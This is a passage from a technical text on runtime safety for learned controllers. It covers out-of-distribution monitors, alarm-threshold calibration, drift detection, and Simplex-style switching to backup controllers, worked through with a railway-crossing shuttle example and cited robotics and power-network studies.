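Jang and colleagues tested the rule on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, where the actions are continuous. Of the policies it released, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method in the main comparison and 9.2% for one based on adaptive stress testing. The rule also reached a definite decision more often, in 88.6% of cases. When the researchers adjusted all methods to decide in 85% of cases, the rule's advantage over the strongest competitor was smaller, with 4.8% of released policies unsafe compared with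 7.2%.

The theorem behind the rule limits a different quantity:

Pr(the rule releases the policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 0.10

This is a share of all candidates, including those the rule rejects. If the rule releases half of them, up to 20% of the released policies could be unsafe. If it releases only 10%, all of the released policies could be unsafe. The 4.4% measured in two simulations is therefore not guaranteed.

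The margin q also makes the rule sensitive to how the network scores risk. For each unsafe policy among the 500, the error is 1 − r, and q is the 451st smallest error. Suppose 50 unsafe policies each fail in 20% of conditions, and the network correctly predicts 0.2 for them. Their errors are 0.8, so q is at least 0.8 and the rule releases nothing. When many candidates are unsafe, the network is useful only if it gives unsafe policies values close to 1, even if they fail only occasionally.

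The theorem also assumes that the candidate comes from the same source as the 500 policies. Engineers who train many policies and submit the best one violate this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list this selection as a possible violation. The specified operating conditions must also match the real ones. When the two differed by 30%, the share of unsafe policies among those released rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration.

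Abstaining when the evidence is weak is sensible for any safety-critical controller, because it leaves the existing controller in place. But the 5% threshold is far too high for a railway crossing. With a limit of one in a million, labelling a single policy as safe would take 3 million simulated crossings without a collision, and labelling 500 policies could take 1.5 billion.

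## Monitoring the controller while it runs

The evidence for releasing a controller covers only the conditions its engineers tested, so a monitor runs alongside the controller to check whether those conditions still hold. The monitor computes a number from observations, action scores or shield decisions, though any such number misses some faults. When the number crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm so that a backup controller or a person can take over.

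### Unfamiliar inputs and improbable changes

The simplest monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. If μ is the mean of the normal inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an input x is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A deviation counts for more in a direction where normal inputs vary little. Other detectors estimate how densely normal data surround x, or compute statistics such as the mean and slope over a moving window. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its prediction error is the score. That error can reveal weak brakes, for example, even if every speed and position looks normal on its own.

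In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft with four discrete actions. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and then introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 runs. The table shows the best detector for seven of the faults. AUROC is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would set off an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

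| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Changed dynamics | Transition model | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck actuator | Density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradual change in dynamics | Transition model | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed observations | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% |
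| Changed dynamics after one action only | Transition model | 0.636 | 88% |

Delayed observations resemble the shuttle's stored image, and the detectors detected them poorly because an old observation looks like a normal one. A timestamp, or a direct comparison of successive raw images, would catch the repeated image with almost no extra computation. The ranking comes from one policy in one environment, but it shows that no single detector detects every fault.

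*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics: the mean over an episode and the similarity to a summary of the training data. The paper reports about 5 percentage points higher accuracy than strong rivals, with roughly 600 times less computation. A mean over an episode is better suited to detecting lasting changes than to warning before a particular decision.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train several networks to reproduce normal transitions. They set a cut-off using the networks' errors on further normal transitions, and the monitor raises an alarm if every network's error exceeds it. They report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods and describe the detection rate as guaranteed. However, setting the cut-off from normal data can only limit false alarms,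 and can't guarantee that the monitor will detect a fault that is absent from the data.

A controller with a belief filter already computes a similar score. The denominator of Bayes' rule, Pr(o | a, b), is the probability the model gave to the observation before it arrived. After two "clear" readings at the crossing, an "occupied" reading still has a probability of 10%, so a single one doesn't warrant an alarm. Three in a row have a probability of 0.13%, so they suggest that a train has arrived or the sensor has failed. The monitor therefore has to combine several readings, and it will still miss errors that look like ordinary observations.

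### Action scores and disagreement between networks

A narrow margin between the two best actions means that a small error could change the decision. After two "clear" readings, the shuttle's expected penalty is 0.34 for going and 1 for waiting, so the margin is 0.66. For policies that output probabilities, a low probability for the chosen action is a similar warning sign. *CalVLA* (2026) trains a robot policy to be more confident in runs that succeed than in runs that fail, and treats low average confidence as a sign of failure. The paper notes that high confidence is not a known probability of success. It evaluates how well average confidence ranks runs but sets no alarm threshold.

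Margins are also narrow when two actions are equally good, which is harmless. Requiring a second signal is one way to avoid false alarms in these cases. According to *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the input looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are widely spread. It therefore misses a policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

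Disagreement among several separately trained networks can reveal some of these cases. If M networks give the predictions y₁ to y_M, with mean ȳ, the disagreement is

(1/M) × Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)²

Suppose five networks estimate the penalty for "go" as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.02. If fog changes the estimates to 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 4 and 9, the disagreement rises to 10.8, even though three of the five estimates are still below 2.

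In Mittag and colleagues' tests, disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.72, well below the transition model's 0.87. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, found disagreement more useful in a simulated power network. It recognised unusual conditions about as well as standard novelty detectors (AUROC 0.97–0.99, depending on the number of networks, compared with 0.97–0.98), but was much better at ranking those conditions by the harm they did. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the novelty scores had correlations between −0.22 and −0.16. For a safety monitor, ranking by harm matters more than recognising novelty, because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

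### Time to the hazard and shield interventions

A monitor has to raise an alarm before the state becomes unrecoverable, which happens earlier than the collision. A shuttle 60 m from an occupied crossing reaches the rails in 6 seconds at 10 m/s. It needs 25 m to stop and decides once a second, so it has to start braking within 3 seconds. If a wet road halves its braking, it has to start within 1 second. A monitor that correctly predicts the collision 2 seconds ahead would be too late on the wet road.

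When no formula gives this time, a learned monitor can try to predict the violation. *SMARLA* (2023) uses the policy's action values and reports accurate predictions long before the violations on three benchmarks. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. For an action like "go", the warning must come first because it is useless once the shuttle has started.

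Another signal is the share of decisions in which the shield blocks the policy's choice. A rise can mean that the policy is meeting situations it handles badly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also links this share to lost performance. If the shield intervenes with probability at most η and each intervention changes the reward by at most Δ, the total discounted reward changes by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ). With η = 2%, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2. The paper's experiments report collisions but not how often the shield intervened, so they do not show how useful the signal is. An unchanged rate does not prove safety, because a shield that receives false observations may allow an unsafe action.

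### Estimating risk from a hidden-state model

A monitor with a model of the system can estimate the danger directly. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give each hidden state s a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps. The present risk is then

R = Σ_s b(s) × r(s)

where b is the belief. In their example, an aircraft is about to land while a vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft sees the vehicle only through an imperfect camera, and nobody knows the probability that the driver will cross. The monitor therefore assumes whatever behaviour by the driver, consistent with the observations, gives the highest risk. Similarly, if the chance of a train arriving between the shuttle's two readings could be anything from 0 to 2%, the monitor uses 2%. After two "clear" readings, it reports a risk of 0.15% instead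 of 0.034%.

This caution makes the belief update take a lot of computation, because each possible behaviour leads to a different belief. The paper includes models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor has to track 2ⁿ beliefs. At n = 20, that is about a million beliefs for 41 states. Dropping small probabilities is unsafe, since a state that now seems unlikely may be the only one that explains the next observation.

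Junges and colleagues avoid the list of beliefs by solving a different problem:

1. Copy the model once for each observation received so far.
2. Send every path that contradicts an observation back to the start.
3. From each state s in the last copy, add a step that leads to "danger" with probability r(s) and to "safe" otherwise.
4. Compute the highest possible probability of reaching "danger".

The new method's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. On a version of the airport example with 20,232 states, tracking beliefs exceeded the limit of one second per observation in all 50 test runs. The new method finished all 50, and its slowest answer after 100 observations took 0.16 seconds. Its memory use grows with the length of the run, and on other models tracking beliefs worked just as well.

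These results assume a correct model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns the model from recorded runs and stores a range for each transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges allows. In a task with two robots, a learned model without ranges underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. Most of these errors were small, but in a model with rarely visited states, some high-risk sequences appeared low-risk. The version with ranges almost always overestimated the risk, which is the safer error.

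The ranges helped less reliably when the learner lacked some of the variables that define the state. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors gave risk estimates far from the correct values, and a run on a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. In one of the smaller tasks, a risk estimate took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds without them. Even 20 milliseconds is fast enough for most controllers, so learning the model is the harder part.

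### Setting the alarm threshold

A controller that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If a real fault affects one decision in 100,000 and the monitor detects 95% of these faults, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine, and operators would soon stop taking them seriously.

If the detector's score has no natural scale, engineers can set the threshold the same way as the cut-off for a conformal prediction set. They take N scores from normal operation, using data the detector was not fitted to, and sort them from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

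A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest of them. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires about 2.6 million scores. The scores also have to cover normal variation in weather and traffic, since a threshold set from a million scores collected in one sunny week may cause constant alarms in the first rain.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two high scores in a row. If the scores were independent, this would cut 86 alarms a day to about one every 12 days. Successive scores are correlated, however, so the reduction is smaller. Waiting the extra second also leaves a shuttle moving at 10 m/s with 10 m less in which to stop.

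A strict threshold can make a good detector raise alarms too late. The transition model had the best average ranking in Mittag and colleagues' tests, but with its threshold set to the highest score from a set of normal runs, it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would have flagged 38% of normal steps on average, or about 23 false alarms a minute at one decision a second.

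With a risk estimate, engineers can choose a threshold more directly by comparing the penalty for an accident with the penalty for stopping. For the shuttle, these penalties are 1000 and 1, so the threshold is 0.1%. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) also allows an inconclusive range, and a shuttle whose risk falls within it could take another reading.

Repeated checks need a stricter threshold than a single check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that proposes another action whenever a check rejects one. If each check wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of ten unsafe proposals is about 40%. The remedy is to limit the probability that the set of allowed actions contains any unsafe action, because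 that limit holds however many proposals the controller makes.

### Detecting slow drift

Suppose dirt gradually builds up on the shuttle's sensor, and its rate of false "clear" readings rises from 5% to 20%. After two "clear" readings, the true chance that the crossing is occupied is now

0.1 × 0.2² / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.55%

The controller still uses the old error rate and computes 0.034%. It goes, although the expected penalty is 5.5 and waiting costs only 1. Most of the signals above hardly change:

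| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Possible readings | "clear", "occupied" | "clear", "occupied" |
| Share of first readings that are "clear" | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Margin between actions after two "clear" readings | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement between networks given the same readings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Computed risk after two "clear" readings | 0.034% | 0.034% |
| Time to the hazard after a false "clear" | no train detected | no train detected |
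| Approaches at which two readings do not justify "go" | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| False "clear" readings when a train is known to be there | 5% | 20% |

A shield that still uses the old error rate would block "go" slightly less often than before, when it should block it more often. A novelty detector might notice the dirt if it examined the raw images. The monitor could also count approaches with two "occupied" readings, whose share falls from 9.9% to 7.3%. But the same drop would occur if trains were on the crossing 7% of the time instead of 10%.

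Only the last row shows the fault clearly, and it requires a separate source of information, such as trackside equipment that records when trains pass. Wan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Let α be the chance of allowing an unsafe action, β the chance of blocking it when it is safe, and δ a measure of how different the observations are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Then

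α + β + δ ≥ 1

For two readings, δ falls from 0.89 before the drift to 0.77 after it, so the minimum sum of the two error rates rises from 0.11 to 0.23. If a broken camera sends the same images with or without a train, δ is 0. Any monitor that relies on that camera and allows "go" at 90% of clear crossings will also allow it at 90% or more of occupied ones.

Given the trackside records, a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) can detect the drift. It adds up small deviations that would not justify an alarm individually:

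g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

e_t is 1 for a false "clear" and 0 for a correct "occupied", ν is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance that keeps the sum g near zero in normal operation. With ν = 0.05 and k = 0.05, each false "clear" adds 0.9 and each correct "occupied" subtracts 0.1. The alarm sounds when g reaches a chosen level.

The next table gives average results for independent readings, starting from g = 0. We assume the shuttle approaches the crossing 100 times a day, finds it occupied 10 times, and takes two readings on each of those 10 approaches, which gives 20 usable readings a day.

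| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 304 readings (15 days) | 19 readings (0.9 days) |
| 3 | 1,284 readings (64 days) | 28 readings (1.4 days) |
| 4 | 5,274 readings (264 days) | 38 readings (1.9 days) |

Each step up makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection by only about 10 readings. This trade-off is good for a fault that causes wear but poor at the crossing, where the shuttle makes 140 approaches in the 1.4 days before the alarm. If the shuttle goes after two "clear" readings, each approach now carries a 0.4% risk of a collision, which adds up to 43% over the 140 approaches.

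A check before the first trip is safer. The operator could take 30 independent test readings of a parked train each morning and withdraw the shuttle if four or more are wrong. This would detect a 20% error rate 88% of the time, with a false alarm on 6% of mornings. The operator could then use CUSUM to look for smaller changes over many days.

How well the test works depends on the quantity it adds up. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, CUSUM had the lowest average AUROC of all eight detectors, 0.495, and was not the best detector even for gradual drift. In theory, the shuttle's test works better because it adds up exactly the error that makes crossing dangerous.

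### Thresholds that adapt to conditions

A fixed threshold may be too loose in heavy traffic and too strict on an empty road. Tomashevskiy's shield, published in May 2026, recalculates its limit on the safety cost of the next action at every step:

τ_t = (remaining cost budget / remaining steps) × g

The factor g is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

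In four simulated driving tasks, the shield lowered the average collision rate of a deep Q-network from 8.2% to 0.7%. The experiment compared the shielded policy only with the same policy unshielded, so it does not show that an adaptive threshold is better than a fixed one. The results also suggest that adaptation was incomplete, because the shielded policy's collision rate averaged 0.15% in unchanged traffic and 1.0% in the most strongly changed traffic. The study used few random seeds, so these rates are uncertain.

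The budget rule is risky for actions that cannot be undone. Suppose a budget of 1% covers ten decisions. The rule limits the first to a risk of 0.1%, but if the first nine use none of the budget, it allows the last to carry the full 1% in light traffic. Adapting to measured traffic also makes the threshold depend on the sensors. If a slowly developing fault makes them miss other vehicles, the measured density falls and the limit becomes looser. Similarly, if the alarm threshold at the crossing is recalculated from recent error rates, it could rise until a 20% error rate no longer triggers the alarm. Engineers should therefore keep a fixed upper limit that no recalculation can exceed.

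### Handing over when the networks disagree

Zhang's September 2026 power-network study uses disagreement among a learned controller's networks to decide when the controller should hand over to a conventional optimisation program. The controller sets generators and batteries, and makes discrete choices such as switching capacitor banks and changing transformer taps. Each network predicts a distribution of future reward, and the disagreement score measures how far these distributions lie from their average.

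Zhang sets the threshold from harmful cases instead of normal ones. The method collects simulated states in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference policy and sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of their disagreement scores, so about 90% of these states would trigger a handover. Each trained controller needs its own threshold, because scores from different sets of networks are not on the same scale.

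With this threshold, the optimisation program took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. These handovers removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in the critical states and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. Raising the threshold to the lowest 20% reduced handovers to 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using the conventional program most of the time. The tests included many deliberately unusual conditions, so handovers might be rarer in ordinary service, but the study gives no false-alarm rate for normal days.

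All the results come from simulation, and the harmful states used for calibration came from artificial changes in load, solar output and prices. Another kind of fault could cause harm without making the networks disagree. The handover helps only if the optimisation program receives correct measurements and can find a workable action in time.

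## Switching to a backup controller in time

A backup controller can prevent an accident only if it takes over while the state is still recoverable. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is unrelated to the simplex method for linear constraints. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An unverified controller, such as a trained policy, proposes actions. A monitor checks each one, and a switch hands control to the backup controller if the action fails the check. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the general term for keeping a system safe while an unverified controller runs. A Simplex switch may leave the backup in control for many steps, whereas a shield usually replaces one action at a time.

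The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The check before each action

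The monitor tests whether the backup could still recover after the proposed action:

1. Compute the state that the proposed action would lead to by the next decision.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. If the backup avoids the hazard and ends somewhere it can stay safely, such as at a standstill, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the backup now.

If the system starts in a state from which the backup controller works, it always stays in such a state. Each approved action leads to another such state, and if an action fails the check, the backup still works from the current state. This holds for any learned controller, provided the model is accurate and the state estimate is correct.

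For simple systems, engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance, which makes the check very fast. Simulation works better for complex systems, but its errors grow as the recovery gets longer. An aircraft that cannot stop in the air needs a recovery that ends in another safe state, such as a circle it can fly repeatedly.

The backup may be a complicated program that sometimes finds no solution. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the guarantee can still hold if the system stores the last recovery plan that passed the check and follows it when the program fails to produce a new one.

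### The last safe switching point

Suppose the shuttle approaches an occupied crossing at 5 m/s. It brakes at 2 m/s², the brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the command, and the monitor checks once a second. If the learned controller stays in control, the shuttle can travel 5 m before the next check. If the shuttle has to brake at that check, it travels another 2.5 m before the brakes respond and 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 m while braking. So the monitor can safely leave the learned controller in control only if the shuttle is at least 13.75 m from the rails.

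At a check 14 m away, the shuttle may continue for another second and can still stop with 0.25 m to spare. At 13 m, the backup has to take over immediately. If it waits for the next check, the shuttle reaches the rails at 1.7 m/s. In general, the required distance is

d = v × (time between checks + brake delay) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the braking rate.

| Conditions | Until next check | During delay | While braking | Switching point |
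|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 m | 2.5 m | 6.25 m | 13.75 m |
| Wet road, braking at 1 m/s² | 5 m | 2.5 m | 12.5 m | 20 m |
| Brake delay of 1 second | 5 m | 5 m | 6.25 m | 16.25 m |
| Five checks a second | 1 m | 2.5 m | 6.25 m | 9.75 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 25 m | 40 m |

The switching point also depends on the learned controller's proposed action. If that action is to accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check, the shuttle needs 17.5 m. At 15 m, the shuttle may hold its speed but not increase it.

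Checking more often gains 4 m in this example without any change to the brakes, but the check must be fast. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) found that, on a robot's own computer, a learned model typically took 590 milliseconds to evaluate and rank the candidate actions, while the safety check took 14. At 5 m/s, the shuttle would travel almost 3 m during the ranking and 7 cm during the check. If the ranking is late, their robot doesn't wait for it and uses the original proposal, which still has to pass the check.

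### Switching too late or too early

A common alternative is to simulate the learned controller instead of the backup and switch when the simulation ends in a hazard. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be unsafe. Suppose the shuttle is 10.5 m from the rails and the monitor looks two seconds ahead. The simulation ends 0.5 m short of the rails, so the monitor lets the learned controller run for another second. At the next check the simulation ends in a collision, but the shuttle is now 5.5 m from the rails and needs 8.75 m to stop. Looking 2.75 seconds ahead would be enough at this speed, but not on a wet road.

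Switching at the edge of the backup's recoverable states is safe, but Miller and colleagues point out that it can rule out safe uses of the learned controller. For example, a shuttle driving over a clear crossing must pass through positions where it can no longer stop before the rails. If the only backup is "brake", the monitor will never let the shuttle cross. Engineers need a second backup that drives the shuttle clear of the rails, and the monitor may approve "go" only if this backup would finish before any train could arrive.

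More backups give the learned controller more freedom. According to Hobbs and colleagues, when a system has several recovery manoeuvres, a popular rule is to wait until only one is left and then use it. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has a single manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine. But separate backups can conflict. For example, a system that deals with the most urgent hazard first may avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden area.

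Switching too early is also a problem, because operators may turn off a system that intervenes needlessly. To find out when the F-16's system should intervene, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they concluded that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The shuttle's rule would also meet this standard, since the shuttle brakes with at most one second to spare.

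### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch "latched" if it keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, and "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the check passes again. The F-16 system is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

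An unlatched switch can alternate rapidly between the learned controller and the backup. Suppose the backup takes over 13 m from the rails at 5 m/s. Two seconds later the shuttle is 5.25 m away and has slowed to 2 m/s. The switching point at that speed is 4 m, so the monitor returns control to the learned controller, which holds its speed, and a second later the backup has to brake again. The shuttle never becomes unsafe, but the repeated switching wears out the equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

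The usual way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is to make the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for the backup taking over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues do this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* for a simulated rover that drives between obstacles. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so no new switch can happen in the next four steps.

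With the shuttle's numbers, the same rule would require a distance of 33.75 m from the rails. A shuttle waiting at the crossing stays closer than that, so the backup controller would never hand control back. The shuttle needs a release condition based on the hazard, for example that it has stopped and the crossing is confirmed clear. Phan and colleagues also use a second method, which simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it if no step would trigger a switch to the backup. An error in that simulation can cause another switch but not an accident, because the ordinary check still applies to every action.

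### Retraining while the backup is in control

Switching back to the learned controller helps little if it immediately repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the backup is in control. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action that the system does not carry out. A simulation predicts the result, and the training algorithm penalises the proposal if the backup could not have recovered from it.

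The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 new starting points. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met.

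Their second test is closer to the shuttle's problem, because the action cannot be undone. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the controller cannot remove an excessive dose. The backup can only turn off the pump, so the check must reject a dose if blood sugar would fall too low even with no more insulin. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained controller. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in every run, and the retrained one never did.

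These experiments used continuous actions and assumed that the controller had access to the full state. Retraining in service also creates a network that nobody has verified or tested. The Simplex safety argument still holds because it doesn't rely on the learned controller, but earlier evidence about how often the controller completes its task no longer applies.

### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues treat the choice of controller as a reinforcement-learning problem with two actions, "use the learned controller" and "use the backup". The reward is higher for using the learned controller, and they modify it to penalise reaching a hazard. They prove that if the best switching rule under the modified reward earns a total reward of at least zero, it is safe and the best of all safe rules. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, the trained rule used the learned controller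 significantly more than existing methods did.

The theorem is about the best switching rule, which training may not find. A learned rule is another neural network whose mistakes can cause an accident, so engineers have to verify it or put a conventional check behind it. Adding a conventional check gives up some of the extra freedom but is much easier to justify.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a method that uses a learned value estimate to choose between a trained policy and a fallback known to reach the goal. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal and stays there. This could help with a shuttle that never arrives, but the method does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints.

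### A guarantee that survives a new learned controller

Letting the learned controller propose another action after each rejection weakens the check. In an example from Wan and colleagues' September 2026 draft, a 5% error rate per check becomes a 40% risk of at least one error over ten independent proposals, and 92% over 50. The risk over ten proposals depends on how the errors are related, ranging from 5% if they always occur together to 50% if no two ever do.

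A controller with only two actions can have the same problem if it repeats one of them. Suppose a train is standing on the crossing, the policy proposes "go" every second, and the monitor checks only the latest reading. If each reading has a 5% chance of being falsely "clear", the monitor has a 40% chance of letting the shuttle go within ten seconds.

Wan and colleagues' remedy for repeated proposals is to limit the probability that the whole set of allowed actions contains an unsafe one. The monitor computes this set without relying on the proposal. The paper's first theorem states that, for a single decision, this probability is exactly the risk from the worst possible learned controller. The proof has two parts:

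- The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the set, so it can carry out an unsafe one only if the set contains one.
- A hostile controller that knows the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, so no lower limit holds for every controller.

Over a run of T decisions, the probability of a violation is then at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t limits the chance that the set contains an unsafe action at decision t, and η is the remaining risk that the backup's own safety argument fails. Nothing in this formula refers to the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. A worse controller only makes the backup take over more often.

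The guarantee holds only if the learned controller has no other way to operate the equipment and cannot influence the check, for instance through a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence. The limits α_t must also hold whatever the controller does, which excludes conformal margins calibrated on runs of one particular policy.

Even with a certified set, risk can build up over time, as it does when the shuttle repeatedly requests to go. To limit this, Wan and colleagues propose keeping a list of possible states that contains the true one throughout the run, except with a small probability Γ. The monitor allows only actions that are safe in every state on the list, so the total risk is at most Γ + η.

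At the crossing, the monitor could remove "occupied" from the list once the readings so far, taken together, are at least 1,000 times as likely with a clear crossing as with an occupied one. Each "clear" reading multiplies this ratio by 18 and each "occupied" reading divides it by 9.5, so the monitor needs at least three "clear" readings. If a train is standing there and the readings are independent, the chance that the monitor wrongly removes "occupied" is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the shuttle waits.

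The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to compute which actions are safe in each state. It is mainly useful in practice for testing safety arguments. An argument that relies on how often the current policy proposes unsafe actions will no longer hold after the next policy update.

### When two situations look alike

The second theorem is the limit α + β + δ ≥ 1, which also applied to the shuttle's dirty sensor. It means that if two situations look alike but need different actions, no check can be both reliable and useful.

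If α limits the probability of a wrong approval and β limits the probability of a needless block, the check allows "go" with a probability of at least 1 − β when the crossing is clear and at most α when it is occupied. The check depends only on the observations, so if their probabilities in the two situations differ by at most δ, the probability of allowing "go" also differs by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β − α is at most δ, which proves the theorem.

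If fog reduces δ to 0.3, a monitor that allows "go" at no more than 0.1% of occupied crossings must block it at nearly 70% of clear ones. No algorithm can improve on this without better information. With the shuttle's normal sensor, δ is 0.85 for one reading and 0.99 for five independent readings, so the smallest possible sum of the two error rates falls from 15% to 1%. Copies of the first image add no information, so with them the sum stays at 15%.

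The theorem still allows such systems to operate safely. Engineers may be able to rule out one of the situations in advance, for example with signals that hold trains back while the shuttle crosses. The controller can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as waiting before the rails. If no such action exists, it has to hand over to the backup.

### What to do when no action passes

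Zhong and colleagues define a fixed order of responses for a robot that has no acceptable action:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last position where at least one action was acceptable.
3. Replan, with more candidate actions, greater variety and a shorter horizon.
4. Call a person to take over by remote control.

Within the model, the robot can always stop because the check rejects any action that would leave it unable to brake safely. Stopping first would suit a shuttle in front of the crossing, provided the road behind it is free, but a shuttle already on the rails has to leave them before it stops.

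Several versions were tested in a simulator, with 600 runs each. In the table, "fallback" is how often the robot had to use this list. The learned ranking orders the candidate actions by predicted progress and risk.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Human help | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| With a one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
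| With the full check, including braking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| With the full check and a learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

The full check prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the ranking nearly halved the stuck rate, which suggests that the best way to handle cases where no action passes the check is to propose better actions. The best version still had collisions in 3% of runs, because the check can exclude only hazards that are in its model and its map of obstacles.

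Waiting can also be the wrong last resort. In *PA-SaR*, a November 2026 simulation study of search-and-rescue robots, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues compared planners that differed in how much they allowed for accidental movements. The most cautious planner entered or stayed in burning cells more often than the least cautious one. It may have kept the robot in a burning cell because an accidental movement could push the robot back in after it left, though the researchers did not verify this.

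### The price of overriding

The same study measured how much a backup reduces performance. A robot with a recurrent policy had to find six victims on a 20 × 20 grid within 500 steps. It saw only nearby cells and could move in four directions or wait. When a proposed move would have put the robot too close to a victim, a fire or dangerous ground, the most cautious planner took over for that step. A second version also switched to this planner permanently if the robot discovered nothing new for 40 steps. The table gives averages over 250 test maps.

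| Controller | Found every victim | Collisions per run | Commands from the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 43% | 117.7 | 0% |
| With step-by-step overrides | 30% | 0 | about 37% |
| With overrides and the permanent switch | 40% | 0 | about 65% |
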